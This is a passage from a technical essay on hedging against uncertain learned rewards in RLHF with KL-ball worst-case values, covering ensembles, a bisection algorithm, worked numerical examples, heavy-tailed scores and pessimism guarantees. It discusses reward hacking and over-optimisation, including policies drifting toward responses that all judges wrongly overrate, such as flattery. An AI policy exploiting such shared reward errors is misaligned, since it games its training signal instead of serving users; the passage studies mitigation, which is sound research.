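At a radius of 0.02, the weight of a model that scores the policy one standard deviation below the mean rises by a fifth, and the weight of one that scores it equally far above the mean falls by a fifth. So a small ball changes every model's weight a little instead of putting most of the weight on the worst one.

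The approximation becomes inaccurate at larger radii, and the lower tail determines whether it is too high or too low. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) extends the theory from the normal distribution to others, including the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. For a Laplace distribution, my calculation from the dual formula gives a penalty of 0.20 standard deviations at 0.02 nats, the same as for a normal distribution. At two nats, the penalty is 2.66 standard deviations, compared with 2 for a normal distribution.

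With an ensemble, by contrast, the penalty eventually stops growing.

### Ensembles and the log K threshold

If the adversary discards every reward model outside a group that has probability $p$ under $P$, and keeps the relative weights within the group, the divergence is exactly $\log(1/p)$. Breuer and Csiszár use this to show that the worst case equals the lowest possible score once the radius is at least $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of that score under $P$.

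In an equally weighted ensemble of $K$ models, the lowest-scoring model has probability $1/K$, so any radius of at least $\log K$ gives the plain minimum. This threshold is 1.61 nats for five models and 2.30 for ten, and it is lower if several models tie for the lowest score. Beyond the threshold, increasing the radius doesn't change the worst case, so $\eta$ is zero.

The same limit applies when we can only represent the posterior by samples. A thousand equally weighted samples behave like an ensemble of a thousand models, so the computed worst case can't go below the lowest sample, and it reaches that value at or before a radius of 6.9 nats. The estimate becomes inaccurate well before then. Watson and Holmes warn that the variance of the unnormalised weights grows exponentially with the tilt, which leaves the estimate dependent on a handful of samples.

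### The algorithm

Papamichalis and colleagues give a short procedure for samples with any starting weights. Adapted to reward models, it runs as follows:

1. Score the policy under each reward model, by averaging that model's scores over a set of prompts and sampled responses. This gives $J_1, \dots, J_K$.
2. Pick a trial value of $\lambda = 1/\eta$, multiply each model's weight by $e^{-\lambda J_i}$, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
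3. Compute the KL divergence of the new weights from the old. If it exceeds $C$, reduce $\lambda$; otherwise increase it. Repeat by bisection, halving the interval each time.
4. Average the scores $J_i$ under the final weights.

Bisection works because the divergence never falls as $\lambda$ rises. With the suggested starting interval of $10^{-4}$ to $10^4$, 34 halvings locate $\lambda$ to within a millionth. Each halving needs only $K$ exponentials, so nearly all the computing time is spent on scoring. If $C$ is above the threshold, the search runs to the top of the interval and returns very nearly the minimum score, provided the gaps between scores aren't tiny.

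The worst case has to be recomputed as training changes the policy. Because the weights are already optimal for the adversary, a small change in the policy affects $V(C)$ only through the scores. One can therefore hold the weights fixed, take a step that raises the weighted average reward, and then compute new weights.

Sampling noise biases the estimated worst case downward. If step 1 uses few responses, some models will score the policy too low by chance, and tilting gives those models extra weight. Choosing the response with the highest score creates the opposite bias.

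### A worked example

Suppose ten equally weighted reward models score two responses. Response A gets 1 from all ten. Response B gets 2 from eight of them and −1 from the other two, so its mean is 1.4 and its standard deviation is 1.2. B ranks above A on the ordinary average.

Tilting has no effect on A, whose worst-case value is 1 at any radius. For B, it moves weight to the two dissenting models. If they hold a total weight of $q$, the expected reward of B is $2 - 3q$, which equals 1 when $q$ is a third. Raising their weight from a fifth to a third requires a divergence of

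$$\tfrac13\ln\frac{1/3}{0.2} + \tfrac23\ln\frac{2/3}{0.8} \approx 0.170 - 0.122 = 0.049 \text{ nats}$$

At any larger radius, the rule prefers A. At the crossing, the odds on the dissenters have doubled from 1:4 to 1:2. The dissenters score B three points lower than the others do, so $e^{3/\eta} = 2$ and $\eta \approx 4.33$.

| Radius $C$ (nats) | Weight on the dissenters | Price $\eta$ | Worst-case value of B | $\mu - s\sqrt{2C}$ |
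|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 9.0 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 0.049 | 33% | 4.3 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 3.1 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.94 | −0.57 | −0.30 |
| 1.61 | 100% | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 |

The normal formula slightly overestimates the worst-case value throughout the table because the scores for B have a long lower tail. It would put the switch to A at 0.056 nats. At three nats it gives an underestimate of −1.54, which is below all ten models' scores. The exact value stays at −1 from 1.61 nats onwards. This threshold is $\log 5$ because two of the ten models tie for the lowest score.

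A fixed KL penalty coefficient of 4.33 would still favour B, with a value of 1.21. A wins only if the coefficient is below 2.24. If all the scores were ten times larger, the switch from B to A would still come at a radius of 0.049 nats, but the coefficient at which it occurs would rise to 22.4.

### When the worst case is infinite

The dual formula requires $E_P[e^{-J/\eta}]$ to be finite for at least one $\eta$. If it is infinite for all of them, the loss $-J$ has no finite exponential moment, and Breuer and Csiszár prove that the worst-case value is minus infinity at every positive radius. All such policies therefore tie for last place.

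To see why, suppose that the probability of $J$ falling below $-n$ is $n^{-3}$. This distribution has a finite mean and a standard deviation of only 0.87. If the adversary moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the weight onto the reward models that score the policy below $-n$, the divergence is at most $\varepsilon \times 3\ln n$, while the expected reward falls by roughly $\varepsilon n$ or more. Since $n$ grows much faster than its logarithm, the fall in expected reward per nat of divergence has no limit. With a radius of 0.01 and $n$ equal to a million, the adversary can move 0.024 per cent of the weight, which lowers the expected reward by more than 240. The small-radius formula gives a fall of 0.12, but it doesn't apply here, because its proof also assumes finite exponential moments.

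Normal distributions are safe, and so is any finite ensemble with finite scores. Student's $t$ distribution is not, and it arises naturally in Bayesian regression when the noise level is unknown. Only the lower tail matters for this purpose. A few absurdly high scores can't make the worst case infinite, although they can inflate the mean from which the penalty is subtracted. (Heavy-tailed errors also cause trouble for the policy KL penalty, where they vary across responses instead of across reward models.)

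In an intermediate case, the exponential moment is finite only for $\eta$ above some positive limit. The worst-case value is then finite, but the optimal $\eta$ can't fall below that limit, so the penalty grows at least in proportion to the radius. For some of these distributions, Breuer and Csiszár show that beyond a certain radius no member of the ball attains the worst-case value, though some come arbitrarily close.

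A worst case computed from a finite set of samples is always finite, even when the true worst case is infinite, because it can't fall below the lowest sampled score. With a heavy lower tail, however, the computed value tends to keep falling as the number of samples grows. Repeating the calculation with ten times as many samples is an easy way to check for this.

The usual remedy is to clip the rewards, replacing any score below some floor with the floor. Watson and Holmes regard a bounded loss as a reasonable assumption for almost all applied problems, and remark that in finance one could cap losses at the GDP of the United States. Clipping guarantees a finite worst case, but with a heavy tail its value depends largely on where the floor is. In the example above, a radius of 0.01 lowers the expected reward by at least 0.48 if the floor is −1,000, and by at least 240 if it is −1,000,000. A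 floor high enough to keep the penalty moderate also gives every outcome below it the same score, so the hedge no longer distinguishes between poor and disastrous responses.

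## What does the ball contain when the reward itself is uncertain?

The calculations so far start from a weighted set of reward models, whereas in the original method Watson and Holmes take the loss function as known. They concede at the end of their paper that their framework ignores errors in it. In their vaccine example, the vaccine's efficacy is uncertain, while the value of a quality-adjusted year of life is given as £21,000. Training on a learned reward reverses this. We can sample as many of the policy's responses as we like, so we know very well what it does, but we don't know how good those responses are.

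The repair is to treat the choice of reward function as the unknown state. Let $\theta$ label the candidate reward functions, so that $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that candidate $\theta$ gives to a response. The loss of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$L_\pi(\theta) = -E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

This loss is known in the sense the method requires, because anyone who knew the right $\theta$ could compute it. The distribution $P$ over $\theta$ now represents all the uncertainty about the reward, and the worst-case formulas apply unchanged.

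This rules out the most obvious way to use the method, which is to put a ball around a single reward model. Many training runs have only one. $P$ would then put all its probability on one $\theta$, and every other $Q$ would be infinitely far away, so the ball would contain only that reward model at any finite radius. The radius matters only if $P$ spreads its probability over more than one $\theta$.

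With an ensemble, each $Q$ in the ball is a new set of weights $q_k$ on the members. Expected reward is linear in the weights, so each $Q$ has the same effect as the single reward function $\sum_k q_k r_k$. In other words, the ball is a set of weighted averages of the members. If the members value an extra hundred words at anything from 0.1 to 0.4 points, so does every reward function in the ball. (Some methods draw the ball around the preference data instead, including a variant of direct preference optimisation that Liu and colleagues mention.)

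### Building the nominal distribution

The most common choice for $P$ is an ensemble, but full-sized copies of a reward model take a lot of compute to train and a lot of memory to run. Many teams therefore freeze one language model and train several small scoring heads on top of it, or several low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to its layers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich, also covers dropout, which turns one model into many by randomly switching off units each time it scores a response.

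A Bayesian last layer replaces the ensemble's few members with a continuous distribution. The score is $w \cdot z$, where $z$ is a list of features, often several thousand numbers, that the frozen language model computes for a response. With a normal prior on the weights $w$, the posterior is approximately normal with some covariance $H^{-1}$. $H$ is the sum of $(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$ over the training pairs, plus a term for the prior, where $z^+$ belongs to the preferred response and $z^-$ to the other. The standard deviation of a response's score is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$, which is large when the response relies on features in which the training pairs seldom differed.

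This is the linear case in which the lower confidence bound $\mu - s\sqrt{2C}$ is exact. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, reach the same rule from another direction. Their adversary may choose any last-layer weights in an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat w$:

$$(w - \hat w)^\top M\,(w - \hat w) \le b^2$$

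Shifting the mean of a normal distribution with covariance $M^{-1}$ by $\delta$ gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\delta^\top M\delta$ nats between the shifted and original distributions, so this adversary produces the same worst case as a KL ball of radius $b^2/2$.

Their $M$ differs from $H$ in one respect that could matter. It adds up the features of each response separately, whereas $H$ uses the differences within pairs. If the two responses in every training pair were about equally long, the comparisons would carry no information about the value of length, yet $M$ would imply that its weight is well known.

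Other reward models output a distribution of scores for each response, as a mean and variance or a set of quantiles. These need more care because the spread may reflect disagreement among annotators instead of a lack of data. *RewardUQ* classes the spread in mean-and-variance models as disagreement. If half of all readers like a joke and half don't, we can know its average rating exactly, and then we have no reason to be pessimistic about it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two separately, using an ensemble for lack of data and repeated annotations for disagreement. A separate distribution for each response also doesn't show whether errors on different responses are correlated, which matters a good deal.

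$P$ need not come from comparisons. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) starts from a reward function that a designer wrote by hand, and treats it as evidence about the reward the designer intended. In its main example, the designer has in mind a landscape of grass, dirt and a target, and forgets that lava might exist. Any value for lava would lead to the same behaviour in that landscape, so the written reward is no evidence about lava, and the posterior over its value stays wide.

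### Rewards need a zero point

Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, every reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant. This constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. The constants are harmless when the ensemble is averaged, because they raise or lower every policy's score equally, but they can distort a worst-case expectation. If one member's scores all happen to be ten points higher than the others', the adversary puts no weight on that member at a large radius, however good it is. The constants also inflate the ensemble's standard deviation, a problem that *RewardUQ* describes as often overlooked and addresses with an extra training term that pulls scores towards zero.

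A more direct remedy is to score each policy by its improvement over the reference policy under the same reward model, $J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Both policies answer the same prompts, so the constants cancel. The reference policy scores zero under every member, so the best worst-case value can't be negative. Zhang and colleagues similarly subtract the scores of reference responses, which can be human-written answers or samples from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead centres the scores for each prompt before taking the minimum across an ensemble.

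The zero point affects which policy is chosen. *Inverse Reward Design* tried three: the starting state, the average behaviour in the training landscape, and a correction for the total reward on offer. Measuring from the starting state makes the agent tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The average training behaviour worked best, probably because the test landscapes resembled the training ones.

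### What calibration means here

Predictions are calibrated if, among comparisons given a 70 per cent chance of a particular outcome, about 70 per cent have that outcome. The hedge also requires the spread of $P$ to match the size of the reward's actual errors. The penalty on a policy is roughly $s\sqrt{2C}$, so if the ensemble's standard deviation $s$ is half what it should be, the radius $C$ must be four times as large to compensate. If the spread is too small for some kinds of response and about right for others, no single radius is correct for both.

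*RewardUQ* tests the spread as far as comparisons between responses allow. It converts bounds on the scores into bounds on the probability that one response beats another, then measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside them. On reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all four methods had an average error below 0.1 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for the bounds. The low error for the bounds is weak evidence of their quality, since very wide bounds would also give a low error. No method was best in every case. The size of the language model and whether it had already been through reward training mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models tended to be overconfident.

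These tests use a fixed set of comparisons, whereas optimisation moves the policy towards responses that such sets rarely contain. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty during training, with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. Their last-layer uncertainty rose with the gap between the two rewards. On Reddit summaries, the spread of an ensemble of three smaller models did not reliably rise with the gap. This is encouraging for last-layer methods, but a correlation does not show that the uncertainty estimates are the right size. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* assumes that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error. Liu and colleagues regard valid uncertainty estimates for rewards of this kind as largely an open problem.

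The labels may be part of the difficulty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that a label recording only the winner does not distinguish a 51 per cent preference from a 99 per cent one. It recommends training on stated degrees of confidence, which AI judges can supply easily.

### One formula behind three rules

The same paper gives the fullest account of how to turn a distribution over scores into a single reward. It applies the fixed-price form to one response at a time, with $\beta$ as the adversary's price per nat and the response's score $r$ in place of $J$. The result is an *effective reward*,

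$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta \log E_P\!\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

which can go straight into an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Writing $t$ for $1/\beta$ and expanding the logarithm in powers of $t$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 t + \tfrac{1}{6}\kappa_3 t^2 - \tfrac{1}{24}\kappa_4 t^3 + \dots$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the score. The third cumulant, $\kappa_3$, is negative when a few reward models score the response far below the rest, and the fourth, $\kappa_4$, is positive when the tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution. A negative $\kappa_3$ and a positive $\kappa_4$ both lower the effective reward further than the variance alone would.

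In 2024, Thomas Coste and colleagues introduced three rules for combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. All three follow from this formula. It approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the minimum as $\beta$ goes to zero. If $m$ of the $K$ models tie for the lowest score, the effective reward for small $\beta$ is about $\min_k r_k + \beta\log(K/m)$, and the second term vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. Stopping the expansion after the variance term gives the third rule, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. This rule is exact if the score has a normal distribution, because all the later terms are then zero.

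Response B from the worked example shows how well the variance rule works when the scores are not normal. Eight models give it 2 and the other two give it −1, so its mean is 1.4 and its minimum is −1.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward of B | Variance rule, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |
| 0.05 | −0.92 | −13.00 |

At $\beta = 1$ the variance rule gives too high a value because it leaves out the negative $\kappa_3$. At small $\beta$ it falls far below −1, a value that no reweighting of the ten models could produce.

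Even so, the paper recommends the variance rule as the default for small ensembles because a few scores give poor estimates of the higher terms. They also give a poor estimate of the variance, with a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71 per cent for five models. The exact formula gives a value that is too high on average, because a small ensemble will often miss the rare reward model that would have scored a response very badly.

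That bias matters if $P$ is a wider posterior from which the five models were sampled. If $P$ is just those five models with equal weights, there is nothing to estimate, and little reason to prefer an approximation that can fall below every score.

### The optimistic mirror image

The paper also derives an optimistic counterpart, $\beta\log E_P[e^{r/\beta}]$. It comes from a Bayesian view of reinforcement learning in which a response counts as optimal with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after a shift that makes the highest possible reward zero. The derivation averages this probability over the uncertain reward, then updates the reference policy by Bayes' rule. In the expansion, the variance and $\kappa_4$ terms change sign, so uncertainty becomes a bonus. With $\beta = 1$, response B is worth 1.79, well above its mean.

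Bayesian reasoning about an uncertain reward therefore doesn't have to produce caution, and this version would steer the policy towards responses on which reward models disagree. The bonus depends on the assumption about optimality, though. Ordinary expected reward depends only on the mean, so it gives neither a bonus nor a penalty.

### Tying two coefficients together

The paper uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary's penalty and the policy's KL penalty, although the pessimistic derivation doesn't require this. It acknowledges that the two penalties have different roles but uses one coefficient for both "for simplicity".

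The tie has side effects. For a normally distributed score, the adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the variance alone, which takes a divergence of

$$C = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

So a fixed $\beta$ implies a different radius for each response. With $\beta = 1$, a response whose score has a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a radius of 0.125 nats, and one with a standard deviation of 2 gets 2 nats. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ and then renormalises. Pessimism contributes a factor of exactly $e^{-C}$, where $C$ is the response's radius, which is about 0.88 for the first response and 0.14 for the second. Halving $\beta$ to let the policy move further from the reference also quadruples every radius.

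The paper contains derivations and an illustrative figure but no experiments, so its case for $\lambda = 1/2\beta$ over a tuned $\lambda$ is theoretical. It suggests that tuning may have helped in earlier work by compensating for poor calibration. If so, setting $\lambda$ by formula would leave the miscalibration uncorrected.

### One adversary for the policy, or one for each response?

Defining an effective reward for each response lets the adversary put its weight on different reward models for different responses. The worst-case rule does not allow this, because the adversary must choose one distribution over reward models and apply it to everything the policy does.

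This freedom never makes the result less pessimistic. For a list of scores $r$, one from each reward model, let $F(r)$ be the lowest expected score that any $Q$ in the ball gives. $F$ is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave, and Jensen's inequality for concave functions gives

$$F\big(E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\big)\ \ge\ E_{y\sim\pi}\big[F(r(y))\big]$$

The left side averages the scores over the policy's responses first, so the adversary chooses one $Q$ for all of them, whereas on the right side it chooses a separate $Q$ for each response. The two sides are equal if the same $Q$ is the worst for every response. The argument also holds with a fixed penalty per nat, since the penalty doesn't depend on the scores.

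The two rules can choose different policies. Suppose two equally weighted reward models score three answers to a prompt. Answer A gets 2 from one model and 0 from the other, B gets 0 and 2, and C gets 0.9 from both. A policy that gives A half the time and B the other half averages 1 under either model, so a single adversary can't push it below 1 at any radius, while C guarantees only 0.9. But an adversary that treats each answer separately can shift weight towards whichever model scores that answer 0. A radius of 0.005 nats is enough to bring A and B down to 0.9 each, and at any larger radius the per-response rule always gives C.

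If either of the two models is right, the even mix of A and B earns an average of 1 and C earns 0.9. The extra pessimism therefore lowers the average by 0.1, but it prevents half of the users from getting an answer worth 0. Someone who minds those answers more than the average reflects could give terrible answers much lower scores in the reward, instead of changing the adversary.

With normal distributions, the difference depends on how errors on different responses are correlated. A single adversary subtracts $\sqrt{2C}$ times the standard deviation of the average score, while separate adversaries subtract $\sqrt{2C}$ times the average of the standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues use this comparison to prove that their method is less conservative than penalising each sample. If a policy spreads over many responses with equal standard deviations, and the errors on any two have a correlation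 of 0.25, the single adversary's penalty is half as large. The single adversary would subtract almost nothing for uncorrelated errors on thousands of prompts, but as much as separate adversaries would for an error common to all of them, such as a bias towards long responses.

Separate adversaries are easier to train against. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in reinforcement learning with several objectives. Applying a non-linear function to each response's scores and then averaging gives an ordinary reward, so some policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt is optimal (leaving aside any policy KL penalty). If one averages the scores before applying the function, the best policy may have to mix responses, as with A and B, but a small sample of responses then gives a biased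 estimate of the gradient. The paper's own method is meant to increase diversity and has no adversary. It draws several responses, takes the highest score under each reward function, and averages those scores, which can also make a mixed policy optimal.

Some evidence also favours the more pessimistic rule. *Inverse Reward Design* planned routes against the worst of a set of sampled reward functions, choosing the worst either once for the whole route or again at every step. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust, which the paper tentatively attributes to the sampling.

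Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each sampled reward function independently has a one in ten chance of rating each kind as dangerous. Among 50 samples, each kind almost certainly has at least one that rates it as dangerous. But the chance that at least one sample rates all three as dangerous is only about 5 per cent, so a single adversary will usually understate the danger of the route. Separate adversaries can combine danger ratings from different samples. With an ensemble of three or five reward models, using separate adversaries may be worth the loss of some good policies.

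## Which reward errors can the hedge catch, and which can it not?

The adversary in a KL ball can only change the weights on reward models that $P$ already includes. It lowers a policy's value when some of those models score the policy worse than others. The hedge therefore catches only errors that show up as disagreement among the models, and many errors do not.

### Some reward model has to object

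In the worked example, every reward model gave response A a score of 1, while B got 2 from most models and −1 from the dissenters. For A to win, the adversary must raise the dissenters' combined weight to a third. If their weight under $P$ is $p$, this takes a radius of

$$C = \tfrac13\ln\frac{1/3}{p} + \tfrac23\ln\frac{2/3}{1-p}$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for dissenters that score B at −10, where a weight of one twelfth is enough.

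| Dissenters' weight under $P$ | Radius at which A wins (dissenters give −1) | Radius at which A wins (dissenters give −10) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0 (A has the higher average) |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0 (A has the higher average) |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 1.67 | 0.29 |
| 0% | none | none |

A rare objection still counts if it is severe, because when weights are small, each tenfold decrease adds only about 0.77 nats in the middle column and 0.19 in the last.

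The bottom row differs in kind from the others, because KL is infinite if $Q$ puts weight where $P$ has none. Kuhn and colleagues trace this to the function that defines KL, $s\log s - s + 1$ with $s = Q/P$, which grows faster than linearly in $s$. If a divergence's function grows only linearly, the adversary can put weight where $P$ has none and the divergence stays finite.

When only a few of the reward models that fit the data score B badly, a small ensemble often contains none of them, which is the case in the bottom row. If one in a hundred such models scores B badly, an ensemble of five has no such member 95 per cent of the time, and the hedge then favours B at every radius. Otherwise, nearly always, exactly one member scores B badly. That member has a weight of 20 per cent, and a radius of 0.05 nats is enough for the hedge to reject B. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*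 describes the minimum across an ensemble as suitable when the reward model might be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. But the minimum only allows for errors in directions where at least one member differs from the rest.

A normal distribution over last-layer weights has no such edge, because it gives some probability density to every set of weights. Shifting its mean by $k$ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of $k^2/2$ nats, which may be large but is finite. The distribution still excludes any reward function that depends on information missing from the features. For example, if the frozen language model computes the same features for a real citation and an invented one, every set of weights gives both the same score.

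### Doubt has to differ between options

Suppose that every policy's reward has a normal distribution under $P$ with the same standard deviation $s$. A policy with mean reward $\mu$ then has a worst-case value of $\mu - s\sqrt{2C}$, so the policy with the highest mean also has the highest worst-case value. The same is true whenever the policies' reward distributions differ only by a shift, because their worst-case values then differ by the same shift.

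*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* gives the simplest case where the hedge does help. One of two actions has an estimated reward that is higher by a small $\epsilon$ but much more uncertain, so the other is the more reasonable choice. With normal distributions, the worst-case rule makes that choice once

$$C > \tfrac12\left(\frac{\epsilon}{s_1 - s_2}\right)^2$$

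For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.02 nats. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.95, it is 2 nats, and if they are equal there is no threshold.

The hedge can still affect the choice of policy when all responses have equal spreads. With a single adversary, it still favours mixing responses with independent errors. Also, if we measure rewards from the reference policy, that policy has no spread, so a large enough radius makes it best to stay there. The hedge can then determine whether to move away from the reference policy, but not in which direction. For example, if the best candidate gains 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, staying is best when the radius exceeds 0.125 nats.

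### Doubt has to grow where training pushes

Reward models in an ensemble typically start from the same pretrained language model and use the same training method, and they are often trained on the same comparisons. Their disagreement reflects what the data leaves uncertain, given what they share. Far from the data, they can all extrapolate the same pattern beyond where it holds.

Suppose true quality rises by 1 point per hundred words up to 500 words and then falls by 1 point per hundred, and no training response is longer than 500 words. Every reward model learns the rise. Their slopes average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 1,500 words the mean score is 15 and the standard deviation is 0.75, but the true reward is −5. The spread does grow with length, only far too slowly. If the slopes have a normal distribution, the worst-case value of a response of $\ell$ hundred words is

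$$\ell\left(1 - 0.05\sqrt{2C}\right)$$

The worst-case expected reward increases with length at every radius below 200 nats and decreases with length at every radius above that, so no radius makes it peak at 500 words. Above 200 nats, the rule also penalises the real improvement up to 500 words.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes the general problem by splitting each judge's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ judges share and an independent part $u$ of its own. The variance of the error in their average score, and their expected disagreement $D$ (the mean squared deviation from that average), are

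$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The formula for disagreement doesn't include the shared error $c$, only the individual errors $u$. If five judges have $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.25$, their average score has an error variance of 1.05, and their disagreement is 0.2. If another five have no shared error and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 1$, their average has an error variance of only 0.2, but their disagreement is 0.8. At the same small radius, the hedge subtracts about twice as much from the second panel's scores, even though that panel is more accurate.

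Search then favours responses that the shared part of the error overrates. For best-of-$n$ sampling with normally distributed errors, the paper shows that the winning response's score overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\log n}$ on average, apart from a constant for each prompt. Adding judges reduces only the $\mathrm{Var}(u)/J$ term in $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$.

The scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If you add some amount $h$ to a response's true quality and subtract $h$ from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. Any statistic computed from the ensemble is therefore the same in both cases, and so is any radius based on it. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measurement, such as an exact check of the answer. A single stronger judge is a poor substitute, because noise in its ratings looks just like an error that all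 the other judges share. The paper's remedy is to compute the judges' errors against each of two outside measurements whose own errors are independent. The covariance between the two sets of computed errors is free of the noise.

### What pessimism guarantees when the truth is in the set

The theory is more encouraging if the true reward is among the possibilities considered. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from a fixed set of data, gives an argument that takes only a few lines. Suppose each policy's true value $J^*(\pi)$ lies within $w(\pi)$ of its estimate $\mu(\pi)$, and let $V(\pi) = \mu(\pi) - w(\pi)$ be the lower end of that range. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises $V$ and $\pi^*$ for the truly best one. Then

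$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J^*(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi)\ \le\ J^*(\pi^*) - V(\pi^*)\ \le\ 2w(\pi^*)$$

The first step holds because $V$ never exceeds the true value, and the second because $\hat\pi$ maximises $V$. The pessimistic choice therefore loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best policy, however uncertain the other policies are. For a policy that maximises $\mu$, the bound is $w(\pi^*)$ plus the uncertainty about the chosen policy, and searching for high estimates tends to find policies with large uncertainty. If the best policy is uncertain by 0.2 and another by 5, the pessimistic choice loses at most 0.4, while maximising $\mu$ could lose 5.2 by choosing the more uncertain policy.

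Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied pessimism to rewards learned from comparisons. Their reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and their confidence set is an ellipsoid around the fitted weights. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$ over the $n$ training pairs, with $z^+$ and $z^-$ as before, and let $\bar z^*$ be the best policy's average features. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability $1-\delta$ the pessimistic policy loses at most

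$$\frac{c}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\ \cdot\ \left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar z^* - v)\right\|$$

where $c$ is a constant. The last factor measures *coverage*. It is large if the best policy relies on features in which the compared responses seldom differed.

The vector $v$ sets the zero point, and a bad choice can make the bound useless. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one action has features $(1,1)$ and the other $(1,0)$, so comparisons give no information about the weight on the first feature. With $v = 0$, the uncertainty about the first action can be arbitrarily large, even though the first feature has no effect on the choice. Setting $v = (1,0)$ keeps the coverage factor at or below 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

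They also construct a four-action problem in which maximising the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons $n$, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. For problems with good coverage, they prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor.

The constant may be very large, though. In the bound, $1/\gamma$ is about $e^R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, so it is about 150 for $R = 5$. When rewards differ a lot, nearly every comparison has the same result, so the comparisons give little information about the size of the difference.

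The bound also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data don't cover the best policy, the pessimistic choice still does nearly as well as the best policy they do cover. There is no guarantee about how it compares with better policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimism avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if the true value of those regions might be high. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) has a favourable example with two possible worlds, in which caution gives up a negligible amount in one and avoids a loss of 1 in the other, but the trade can be much worse in other cases.

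In later work, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) allow any bounded class of reward models instead of a linear one. They train the reward model to fit the comparisons while scoring the current policy as low as possible relative to the reference policy. Their bound covers best-of-$n$ policies and contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$.

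Other pessimistic variants of direct preference optimisation require either knowing the distribution that produced the training responses or having a model whose own responses are well covered by that distribution. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* needs neither. It trains each member of an ensemble on a separate subset of the comparisons, so that their sampling errors are independent, and takes the minimum across members. But its proof assumes finite lists of prompts and responses with no generalisation between them, so it does not directly apply to language models.

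All these theorems assume that the true reward belongs to the class of models considered. They also define the true reward as the reward that the annotators' choices follow. If annotators consistently prefer flattery, the true reward includes it, and the theorems guarantee that the policy will score nearly as well on that reward as the data allow.

The guarantee holds for a KL ball if some distribution in the ball has the true reward as its average. For an equally weighted ensemble of $K$ models that includes the true reward, a radius of $\log K$ is enough. For a well-calibrated normal distribution over a large number $d$ of weights, the radius must be a little over $d/2$ nats to be reasonably sure that the ball contains such a distribution.

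### Does a member have to be right, or only to object?

One reply is that the true reward need not be in the set, as long as anything it would rule out is also ruled out by at least one member of the ensemble. The proof above gives this some support, because it needs $V$ not to exceed the true value of the chosen policy, and an ensemble could meet that condition without any member matching the true reward.

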